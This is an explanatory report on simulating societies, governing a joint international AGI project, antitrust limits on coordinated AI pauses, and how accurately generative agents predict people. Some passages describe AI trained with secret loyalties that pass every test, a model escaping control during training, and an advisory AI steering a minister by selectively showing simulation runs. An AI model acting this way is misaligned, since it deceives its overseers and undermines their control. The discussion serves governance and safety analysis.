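If each month 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs (s) and 20 per cent of unemployed people find one (f), unemployment settles at s / (s + f), or about 4.8 per cent. A training scheme that raised f to 25 per cent would lower unemployment to about 3.8 per cent. Central banks and finance ministries have used much larger models of this general kind for decades. These models are quick to run and fairly easy to inspect, but they treat everyone in a stock, such as the unemployed, as alike.

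Differences between people can change an outcome, and an agent-based model can include them. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, each of whom withdraws once a certain number of others have. The first withdraws whatever happens, the second after one other person has, the third after two, and so on up to 99. Everyone withdraws, and the bank fails. If the second depositor instead waits for two others, only the first withdraws and the bank survives, although the average depositor has barely changed. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots.

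Researchers use agent-based models to study epidemics, traffic and financial markets. Large models of this kind are quite feasible. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Saad (2023) points out that strategy games already simulate hundreds of interacting characters, and that developers could add more characters and give them simple thought processes. He counts a social simulation as large-scale if it models at least tens of thousands of minds, including some of their thinking and their interactions.

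The weakness of these models is that somebody has to write the rules. Language-model agents avoid much of this work, because a modeller can describe a nurse with a mortgage and ask the model what she would do if she heard a rumour about her bank. In 2023 Joon Sung Park led the creation of Smallville, a virtual town of 25 such agents that could remember, plan and interact. Researchers have a good deal of evidence on whether the answers of such agents match those of real people.

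Park now runs Simile, a company he founded with fellow computer scientists Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang to sell simulations of human behaviour. SiliconANGLE (2026) named the pharmacy company CVS Health and the Australian mobile operator Telstra among Simile's first customers. Software developers can use Simile's model to see how simulated users react to a new screen before real users get it, and executives can use it to rehearse their calls with financial analysts. Park said that in one simulated call the model correctly forecast eight out of ten of the analysts' questions.

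Simile's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), announced a $100 million funding round in February. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI* describes a further round of more than $200 million, which valued the company at $2 billion. Bain is enthusiastic about Simile, but it is also one of the investors.

Park's ambitions go well beyond testing screens. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he says that advanced societies in science fiction always have two things, some version of AGI and simulations that "really help guide the society". He sees an opportunity to make a first attempt at such simulations, which he says he would not have claimed even five years ago. But their predictions could take much longer to check than those of Simile's present products. An executive finds out within days whether the analysts asked the predicted questions, while a government would have to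 wait until 2050 to check a prediction about that year.

The Stanford project is closer to what Hassabis has in mind. It combines language models and agent-based methods with established economic measurement. Sophia Kazinnik, one of its researchers, has modelled bank runs and simulated the deliberations of the committee that sets American interest rates. These simulations are research tools for particular questions, such as how a central bank's words affect expectations, and nobody could use them to compare whole futures for a country.

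The most ambitious simulations would contain detailed minds, such as whole brain emulations, which would copy a particular brain closely enough to think as its owner does. As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. Saad thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that people will run thousands of large-scale simulations of some kind within a century, if neither a catastrophe nor strict regulation stops technological progress. He thinks it only about 60 per cent likely that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible in that time. Such minds might make a simulation more faithful, but the people inside it could suffer in every failed future, which would be a serious moral objection to running it.

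### Looking before a leap

Saad suggests that people could use simulations to "look before we leap" when they choose a path towards a very good long-term future. His suggestion is strongest where a choice would lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that later people could hardly change. Trial and error can work for a lending rule, which a government can reverse after a few years, but not for a choice that a civilisation can make only once.

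Even a poor simulator could be valuable for such a choice. Suppose there are two permanent paths, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing blindly is worth 50 on average. A simulator that picks the better path 60 per cent of the time raises this to 60, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time raises it to 80. But suppose people could instead wait ten years, learn more by ordinary means and then make a choice worth 70 on average. The 60 per cent simulator would do harm if it led them to choose now. A simulator's value therefore depends on what people would do without it and on whether they know how often it is wrong.

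Nobody can check a simulation of the next thousand years against events, so people would have to trust that a model that had done well over five or ten years would also do well over much longer periods. They would also have to trust its owners. Saad warns that designers and users are likely to underestimate how much harm others could do with research simulations. For instance, a general could plan a coup using a model good enough to help a government prevent one.

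Saad also thinks it is unsafe to assume that superintelligence will make large research simulations unnecessary before they become available. If he is right, governments may have to decide how much to rely on simulated futures while the simulators are still fairly crude.

### A superintelligence that only shows

One idea from online discussions of AI safety is to give a superintelligence no power except to advise. It would display simulated pasts and futures, and at first it could change nothing in the real world. People could view many worlds at once hazily, or see one moment in one world sharply. Later they could enter the worlds they liked. They could also replace the AI or switch it off at any time.

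Simulating alternative futures before choosing one appeals to people who fear an AI that acts on its own plans. The simulations must be accurate in fine detail, since someone who steps into a moment in 2080 will take the furniture and the conversation as seriously as the broad trend. People must also trust the AI's choice of what to display, because no one could look at every possible world.

The lending example shows how much influence that choice gives. With the loose rules, 30 of the 1,000 runs end in collapse. If the AI showed a minister ten runs, three of which ended in collapse, the minister would probably think the risk was about 30 per cent, when in the simulation it was 3 per cent. Every run it showed would be genuine. An AI with no power to act could therefore still get its way, unless other people or other AIs could examine the full set of runs and draw their own sample.

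### Advisers for voters and leaders

Plan A relies more on AI advice than on showing people simulated futures. Its forecasters had to explain why American voters and politicians would suddenly agree on sensible policies, such as a yearly payment to every citizen once AI can do most white-collar jobs. According to Astral Codex Ten, they expect today's forecasting tools to grow into a wide range of AI advisers. Voters, politicians and journalists use these advisers to model the future, and the advisers can say convincingly that a policy will go well and that the alternative is mass poverty or worse. After 2040 in the same scenario, superintelligences predict what they can of the future and help governments chart the best possible course. This is very close to using superintelligence to pick a future, and Plan A does it without merging the AI companies.

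Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) gives a strong reason to want such advisers. Hardly anyone in power wants an AI takeover or human extinction, so the essay attributes most of the risk of both to "unforced errors" by people who underestimate the danger. Its estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half on the assumption that people will have reasonable beliefs about that risk. On this view, better foresight would help even if people never agreed on an ideal future, because they agree well enough on what to avoid.

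To help a voter compare candidates, the advisers need to predict accurately what each candidate's policies would do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes start-ups whose AIs bet on prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen. The AIs build a track record as these markets settle. But an adviser's track record can't cover its predictions about the policies that lose the election.

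People also have to believe the advisers, and for the right reasons. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong post, notes that *Plan A* forecasts reliable lie detection for both AIs and humans. That would expose an adviser that was trying to deceive, but not one that was sincerely mistaken.

Forethought suggests ways to build trust without a lie detector. A non-partisan agency could use AI to inform government decisions, or check the AIs that other agencies use. Groups with different politics could each train an AI to seek the truth and see whether the answers converged. The essay also suggests that people may support such methods more readily before they know the results, while each side still expects the answers to favour it. It adds that governments and opposition parties may need access at about the same time if the AIs are powerful enough. If the different groups' AIs gave similar answers, that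 would be good evidence against political bias but weaker evidence of accuracy, because AIs that learned from much the same data could share the same mistakes.

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog raises a different objection, that politicians do not choose policies on their merits. If so, better predictions would change little. The forecasters can answer that voters would have advisers too, so a politician who ignored a clear warning might lose votes at the next election. That would require voters to act on advice they can't easily check. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines AI assistants that think 100 times as fast as people and outnumber them. A voter could ask a second assistant whether the first was right, but could not redo the first one's work.

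## Who would own, command and check a joint project

If a joint project supplied the AI advisers that voters and leaders relied on, the people in charge of it could influence what everyone else believed about the future. A voter who wanted a second opinion would have to get it from the same project. Before anyone uses such a project to choose a future, somebody has to settle who owns it, who gives it orders and who can stop it.

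William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes a detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI" because it borrows the satellite organisation's weighted voting, and he includes a draft treaty in plain English. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks a specific plan is easier to criticise and improve.

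Two other designs make useful comparisons. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, has planned the boards and membership rules of a European CERN for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project that the US government runs alone.

### Who gets in

MacAskill wants nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one suggested for MAGIC.

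Nine countries can reach agreement faster than 190. MacAskill admits that his list is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join. The omission is odd because he chose the group partly for its chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. China might stay out anyway, which would leave the project with a serious rival.

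CFG proposes starting with European countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada, and admitting others in tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and work only on less sensitive research and products. Members could suspend a country's votes, restrict its access to technology or expel it, for example for passing on secrets. Tiers let a project grow without sharing its secrets with every newcomer. But as models became more capable, more of the work would probably become sensitive, leaving partial members with less to do.

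### Shares and votes

MacAskill divides the equity as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, including non-members | 10% | The draft gives non-members no say |
| Later members, including companies | 23% | Only if the holder is a country |

Founders would invest and vote in proportion to their equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it learns, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

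MacAskill's summary adds that two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision. His draft treaty omits this condition, which could let the United States make major decisions alone. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, so if the project counts only the shares that carry votes, each share a company buys increases the American percentage. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and every other share carried a vote, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to make a major decision. With the founders' condition, it would still need five other founders to agree.

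Another reason small founders need that condition is that only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat on the board of governors. If the eight other founders split their 15 per cent by the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent and have no seat.

### Who could start a training run?

Suppose the project's engineers are ready to begin a training run much larger than any before it. The United States wants to start, but the other eight founders want three more months of tests.

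Starting a run is not on the list of major decisions, so it needs only a simple majority. The United States has 52 per cent of the vote, so it can start a run even if every other member votes against it, and no run can start without its support.

The other founders have some indirect influence. The draft treaty calls for a responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for making the AI more capable. The policy needs two thirds of the votes. If all the equity counts, the United States needs another 14.7 per cent to reach that threshold. Until later members buy shares, only the other founders can supply those votes, and the United States needs nearly all of their 15 per cent. They could refuse to approve the policy unless it required three months of tests before every large training run. They would have to insist on this early, because the draft does not require training to wait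 for the policy.

They could also refuse to deploy the finished model. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a model can do harm before it reaches any customer. Someone could steal it, its developers could misuse it, or it could escape their control during training. The treaty would need to specify whether "deployment" includes using a model inside the project, particularly to build the next one.

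Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. As a last resort, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. MacAskill intends these for an emergency in which the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI. If any one leader could use a switch alone, each founder would have a veto over every training run. Requiring several leaders to act together, as in Bostrom's scheme of signed messages, would stop a single government from shutting the project down.

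CFG would let the member governments decide on any significant increase in scale. Independent experts on a Scaling and Deployment Board would propose the increase, and a Member Representative Board, with one political representative from each country, would accept or reject it. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead have Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models.

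MacAskill's rule is the fastest of the three and the one the US government would most readily accept, but it leaves one of the most dangerous decisions to a single member. Adding training runs above a certain size to the list of major decisions would fix this. The United States might then refuse to join, which is why MacAskill gives other countries a say on only a few questions.

### From the boardroom to the engineers

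In MacAskill's plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. This would keep experienced teams together, but it would also put a company's managers between the governments and the AI. Governors would depend on those managers for most of their information.

CFG would have an executive director run daily work and appoint and dismiss the other directors. The member governments could replace the executive director but would stay out of daily decisions. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the organisation and publish some of its findings. It would also plan which extra checks apply when the AI reaches particular abilities, so that nobody has to invent them in a crisis. Oversight of the governments is the weak point, because this board and the Scaling and Deployment Board can advise and audit but cannot overrule them, and the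 governments' own board has no formal outside supervisor.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to find out how hard alignment is, to remain willing to give up a fast race to AGI, and to plan early for what happens afterwards. She proposes seven safety features:

1. **Reporting.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff who disagree have a protected way to say so.
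2. **Pauses.** Staff or leaders can stop work in an emergency. At formal checkpoints, the project must show that it is safe to continue.
3. **A board with legal authority.** Its technical experts decide on new models and on giving existing systems wider permissions.
4. **Audits and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk. A separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
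5. **A geopolitics division.** It follows rivals' progress and plans for theft of the weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.
6. **A verification project.** It develops ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, possibly with controls built into chips.
7. **A plan for automated research.** It limits the authority of AI systems that do research and directs more of their work towards safety.

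For emergency reports, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, but a fast report helps only if the person who receives it is willing to stop the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Interviews are a good way to collect worries and ideas, but they can't show that the features would work, since nobody has run a project like this. Of these features, the board looks the most vulnerable. Congress could give it legal authority, but a president who chose its members could pick people who would never say no.

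### Keeping the weights from one country

MacAskill would encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers already know how to split a key into nine pieces so that any six can rebuild it but any five reveal nothing about it. A spy who stole the pieces held by five governments could not decrypt the weights, and the United States could not leave the project and use a stored copy on its own.

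The split may not protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips have to work with them and a government that controls the data centre might be able to extract them. MacAskill proposes the split only "if technically feasible", and he lists security among the disadvantages of involving many countries. Each founder that hosts a data centre adds another site that spies could target.

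### Who would share the benefits?

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it did not attack any member or train a model above the limit without permission. It could then buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. A country not in good standing would get none of this, and members would exclude it from AI-related trade.

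Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the equity, with half split equally among them and half split in proportion to population. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and 150 countries with 6 billion people were in good standing, a country of 60 million people would receive $333 million from the equal half and $500 million from the other half, or about $14 per person. The American share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American. Americans would also have provided most of the money, but such a project could still be far from sharing its wealth equally.

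The promise about sovereignty could be worth more than the money, but it is harder to enforce. A country that had given up its own frontier AI would be in a poor position to object if members broke the promise.

### Leaving and winding up

Under MacAskill's temporary treaty, members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, since the American share of the vote fell when its permanent terms took effect. But Intelsat's members were bargaining over satellites, whereas Forethought suggests elsewhere in its series that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government if AI improves fast enough. Five years after AGI, the United States might need nothing from its partners, and with 52 per cent of the votes it could block any amendment.

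The draft has no exit clause. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used that right in 2003, when it was already working towards a bomb. According to CFG, CERN's members commit for at least seven years and may then leave. An AI project would also have to decide what a departing member does with its piece of the key, the data centre on its soil and the engineers who know the project's methods. If the project closed, someone would have to destroy the weights or take charge of them. Members could agree on this much more easily before the weights were valuable.

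### Would another arrangement be better?

MacAskill compares his preferred kind of project, led by a coalition of democracies, with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Limits any one country's power, is more legitimate, probably shares more benefits and may have a longer lead | More bureaucracy, which could mean falling behind or making fatal mistakes, and more places for secrets to leak |
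| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, more time to manage risks and possibly better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
| UN-led project | Easier to set up, with fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

He tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible choice. His main doubts are that it would be a very unusual way to govern a technology, that bureaucracy could lead to worse decisions, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He is more confident that people should work out a good version now, in case governments suddenly want one.

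The project would also speed AI up, at least at first. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without the project. He would accept earlier AGI in return for a developer with enough of a lead to stop and start development. Like Brundage's plan, this would help only if the managers then chose to slow down.

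### Could the people in charge seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, warned in 2025 that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. People who plan coups have always needed soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse to help. The researchers described three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

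- A president or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI project could train systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass every test and act only after an army had installed them.
- A few insiders could keep for themselves an AI that was better than anyone at hacking, planning or persuasion.

They recommended rules on what an AI may do for anyone, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several independent parties to the most capable systems. MacAskill's treaty includes a version of the first recommendation, as it would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single person or country. He also thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become a dictatorship, since its members would fear each other and insist on checks. That is plausible, but the United States would still direct most of the day-to-day work.

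A single project makes exclusive access more dangerous, because nobody outside it has AI of similar ability. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson compared one Western project with several. They could not tell which would be more secure or which would do more to reduce racing. A single project could have stronger defences but would be a more tempting target, and it would end the race between Western companies but might lead China to speed up. They leaned against a single project because they were more confident that it would concentrate power.

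The counterargument is that several projects give several people the chance to attempt a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of any project has a 5 per cent chance of attempting one. With a single project and no rival AI to stop it, an attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, so the risk of a successful coup is 4 per cent. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt is about 23 per cent. Five projects are safer only if rivals' AI helps to keep each attempt's chance of success below about 16 per cent. If the five are weakly guarded and each head has a 10 per cent chance of attempting a coup, that threshold falls to about 8 per cent.

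Rivals could help only if they noticed the coup in time and had the means to resist it. Five chatbot companies with no access to the army's systems might be unable to help stop a coup led by a general. Outsiders with the right to inspect the AI and refuse orders would therefore matter more than the number of projects. Having several projects would still make it easier to find outsiders who understood what they were inspecting.

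### What companies may agree among themselves

A project led by the companies would not need a treaty, but it would have to comply with American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of their justification.

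A shared laboratory has a fair chance of being allowed under these rules. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint research the more lenient test and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the act excludes agreements to restrict output. The act would therefore protect the companies' joint research but not a promise to stop building separate models, which is the part that ends the race.

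The main forms of cooperation compare roughly as follows:

| What the companies do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One company pauses on its own | Section 1 does not apply, because there is no agreement |
| They share safety tests, methods and reports of accidents | Usually the rule of reason |
| They pool researchers or computing for joint research | The rule of reason, if the venture qualifies |
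| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| They promise each other to pause | At risk of being illegal per se |
| They merge | The government can sue to block the merger if it may substantially reduce competition |

PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists research consortia and pooled computing among arrangements that can promote competition. But Felstead argues that even the clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping a careful rival might lead to an illegal agreement between the two companies, because the rival would presumably have to consent to the help.

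Safety is a poor defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* says courts may judge professional bodies' standards under the rule of reason if the standards correct a market failure and do not directly affect price or output, but a pause does directly affect output. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to go through years of litigation to find out.

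### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, and wrote that some conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Yildirim reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Bloomberg he did not expect to need one and compared the cooperation to airlines sharing safety information.

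On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. It cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Asking openly for permission may therefore leave a company worse off in court than saying nothing.

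Companies have nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The best-developed proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already introduced in July. The announcement from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) emphasises attacks by foreign adversaries, but the bill also covers weapons, damage to infrastructure and AI that escapes human control.

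It would let companies share information and help each other to reduce these risks, and agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. Before a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they feared and what they planned to restrict. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was their only substantial purpose. The government could still stop a delay likely to increase the overall danger.

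The bill counts hardware and staff as "assistance", so it could protect much of the shared security and safety work in Brundage's plan. It would do little to protect companies that jointly build and sell a superintelligence, because safety would no longer be the only purpose. The bill also exempts the companies' notices from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

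Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He suspects they want barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down, and that the industry should not police itself. This objection does not depend on the companies acting in bad faith.

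Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about joint slowdowns, and the most common view was that agencies should offer guidance but not a formal exemption. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, published in Law360, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

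The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026, which the Mercatus Center welcomed as timely. A company can ask for a review of a particular plan, but Just Security notes that the answer often takes months. It adds that the Frontier Model Forum, through which some developers already share information, includes neither start-ups nor SpaceXAI.

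The critics are right that companies should not decide when to stop competing, but their case against a narrow exemption for sharing warnings and test results is weaker. For a pause, Felstead prefers a law that orders every frontier developer to stop at a stated level of danger, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. A full merger would probably need Congress as well, or at least a government that chose not to block it. The companies could not keep a joint project going for long without the government, which would then want a say in who ran it.

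## How well simulations of society and AI forecasts have predicted

The people running a joint project could use simulations to steer well only if the simulations were accurate. Researchers have modelled society on computers for more than fifty years, and some have checked their models against what people later did. The models' accuracy depends a good deal on what they are predicting. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will catch fire next year, but predicting which ones is much harder. Being able to do both still wouldn't let the insurer predict whether a rumour about its finances will drive its customers away, because each customer reacts to what the others do.

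### Two plans to model the world

World3 is the best-known simulation of the whole world. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported its results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems. World3 uses equations for stocks and flows to simulate population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100, and treats the world as a single country.

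In the "standard run", which assumed that the habits of the time would continue, industry uses up the easily reached resources and has to spend more and more of its capital on extracting the rest. Output collapses during the twenty-first century, and then population falls. In a run with twice the resources, growth lasts longer and pollution causes the collapse instead. The book presented these runs as scenarios and did not claim exact dates.

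Later comparisons with data are less impressive than they first appear. In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, found that thirty years of data fitted the standard run better than the two gentler runs he tested. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared data with four runs of a newer version of the model. Of the two that fitted best, one ends in a collapse caused by pollution and the other in a moderate decline, because new technology limits the damage.

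These two runs separate clearly only after about 2020, so a good fit before then can't show which ending is coming. The decades of data therefore don't show whether technology will be enough, which is what a government would most want to know. Critics at the University of Sussex had already argued in 1973 that the answer depended on the modellers' assumptions. If people got slightly better every year at finding resources and controlling pollution, the model no longer collapsed.

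Dirk Helbing, a physicist turned social scientist at ETH Zurich, later proposed a far more detailed simulation. His FuturICT project would have fed worldwide data in real time into a "Living Earth Simulator", on which governments could test policies. FuturICT was one of six finalists for European Union grants of up to €1 billion over ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission chose two winners, a graphene research project and the Human Brain Project.

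FuturICT has no predictions to check because it lost that contest, though the loss does not show that its simulator would have failed. The Human Brain Project, one of the winners, is a discouraging comparison because it ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain, which its founder had promised to do.

### Predicting single lives

Helbing's simulator would have needed good models of what people do. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an unusually strict test of such models, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, which social scientists had collected from a child's birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had faced eviction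 and whether the main carer had lost a job. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families to train the models and kept the rest for scoring.

They scored the predictions by R-squared, which compares a model with the simplest possible guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The best models in the challenge scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

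An R² of 0.2 is low. Suppose three children have grade averages of 2, 3 and 4. Guessing 3 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. A model with an R² of 0.2 reduces that total to 1.6, for example by predicting about 2.9, 3 and 3.1. These predictions put the children in the right order but barely separate the one who is struggling from the one with top grades.

A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the same outcome, or a similar one, when the child was nine. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so combining them hardly helped. They also mostly mispredicted the same families, those with unusual outcomes. This suggests that much of what mattered was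 missing from the data, in which case a better method would not have found it. Salganik and colleagues point out that other outcomes or other data might be more predictable. The challenge also took place in 2017, before today's language models.

A government choosing a housing policy may need to know only how many families will lose their homes, not which ones. If each of 10,000 families has a 6 per cent chance of eviction, and the evictions are independent, the total will usually fall between 550 and 650. But a recession hits many families at once, so the evictions are no longer independent. The total could then be twice as high, and a model that treats each family separately would not predict this.

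### What an accuracy of 85 per cent means

The residents of Smallville, the virtual town that Joon Sung Park helped to create, were fictional, so nobody could compare them with real counterparts. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated real people instead. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and instructed it to answer questions as that person would.

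On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the agents gave the same answers as the people they simulated 68.85 per cent of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their answers 81.25 per cent of the time. The paper's well-known figure of 85 per cent is the first number divided by the second.

The division is reasonable, since nobody should expect a simulation to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves, but it also makes weak predictions look strong. The middle column below shows the raw figures from a revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The last column divides them by the participants' consistency, which was 79.5 per cent in this version.

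| Basis for the predictions | Same answer as the person | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Basic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent without any simulation, so the table is better read with that score as the baseline. The interview and surveys together close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. This is a real achievement, but a good deal smaller than the 92 per cent figure makes it seem.

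The same information did not help to predict what people did with money. The participants also played five economic games for real stakes, in which they decided, for instance, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The simulated players put more weight on maximizing their earnings than the real players did. This is a concern for simulating a tax, because its effects depend partly on how people change what they do with their money.

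### Digital twins and new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of digital twins, in this case language-model agents that each imitated one real person. Each agent used that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in all, on topics ranging from luxury goods to hiring algorithms.

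The accuracy score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Agents that knew only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers therefore added 0.002, which could easily be due to chance.

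The extra data helped more with the correlation between twins and people, but the correlation was still low. It averaged about 0.20 for the twins, against 0.145 for agents given only demographic facts. A correlation of 0.20 means an R² of about 0.04 at best, similar to the weaker results in the Fragile Families Challenge.

These results look much worse than Park's, partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park and his co-authors compared each person's answers with the agent's across many questions, while Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across people. For example, nearly everyone approves of honesty more than of littering. An agent based only on this pattern would track any one person's answers to both questions quite well, but could not predict which people minded litter most.

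The questions also differed. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The twins were tested on new studies, which their 500 answers covered less closely. But the revised version of Park's paper does show that agents can capture differences between individuals on familiar topics. Agents given interviews and surveys agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulated person 64 per cent of the time. Agents given only demographic facts agreed with the generic person more often than with their own.

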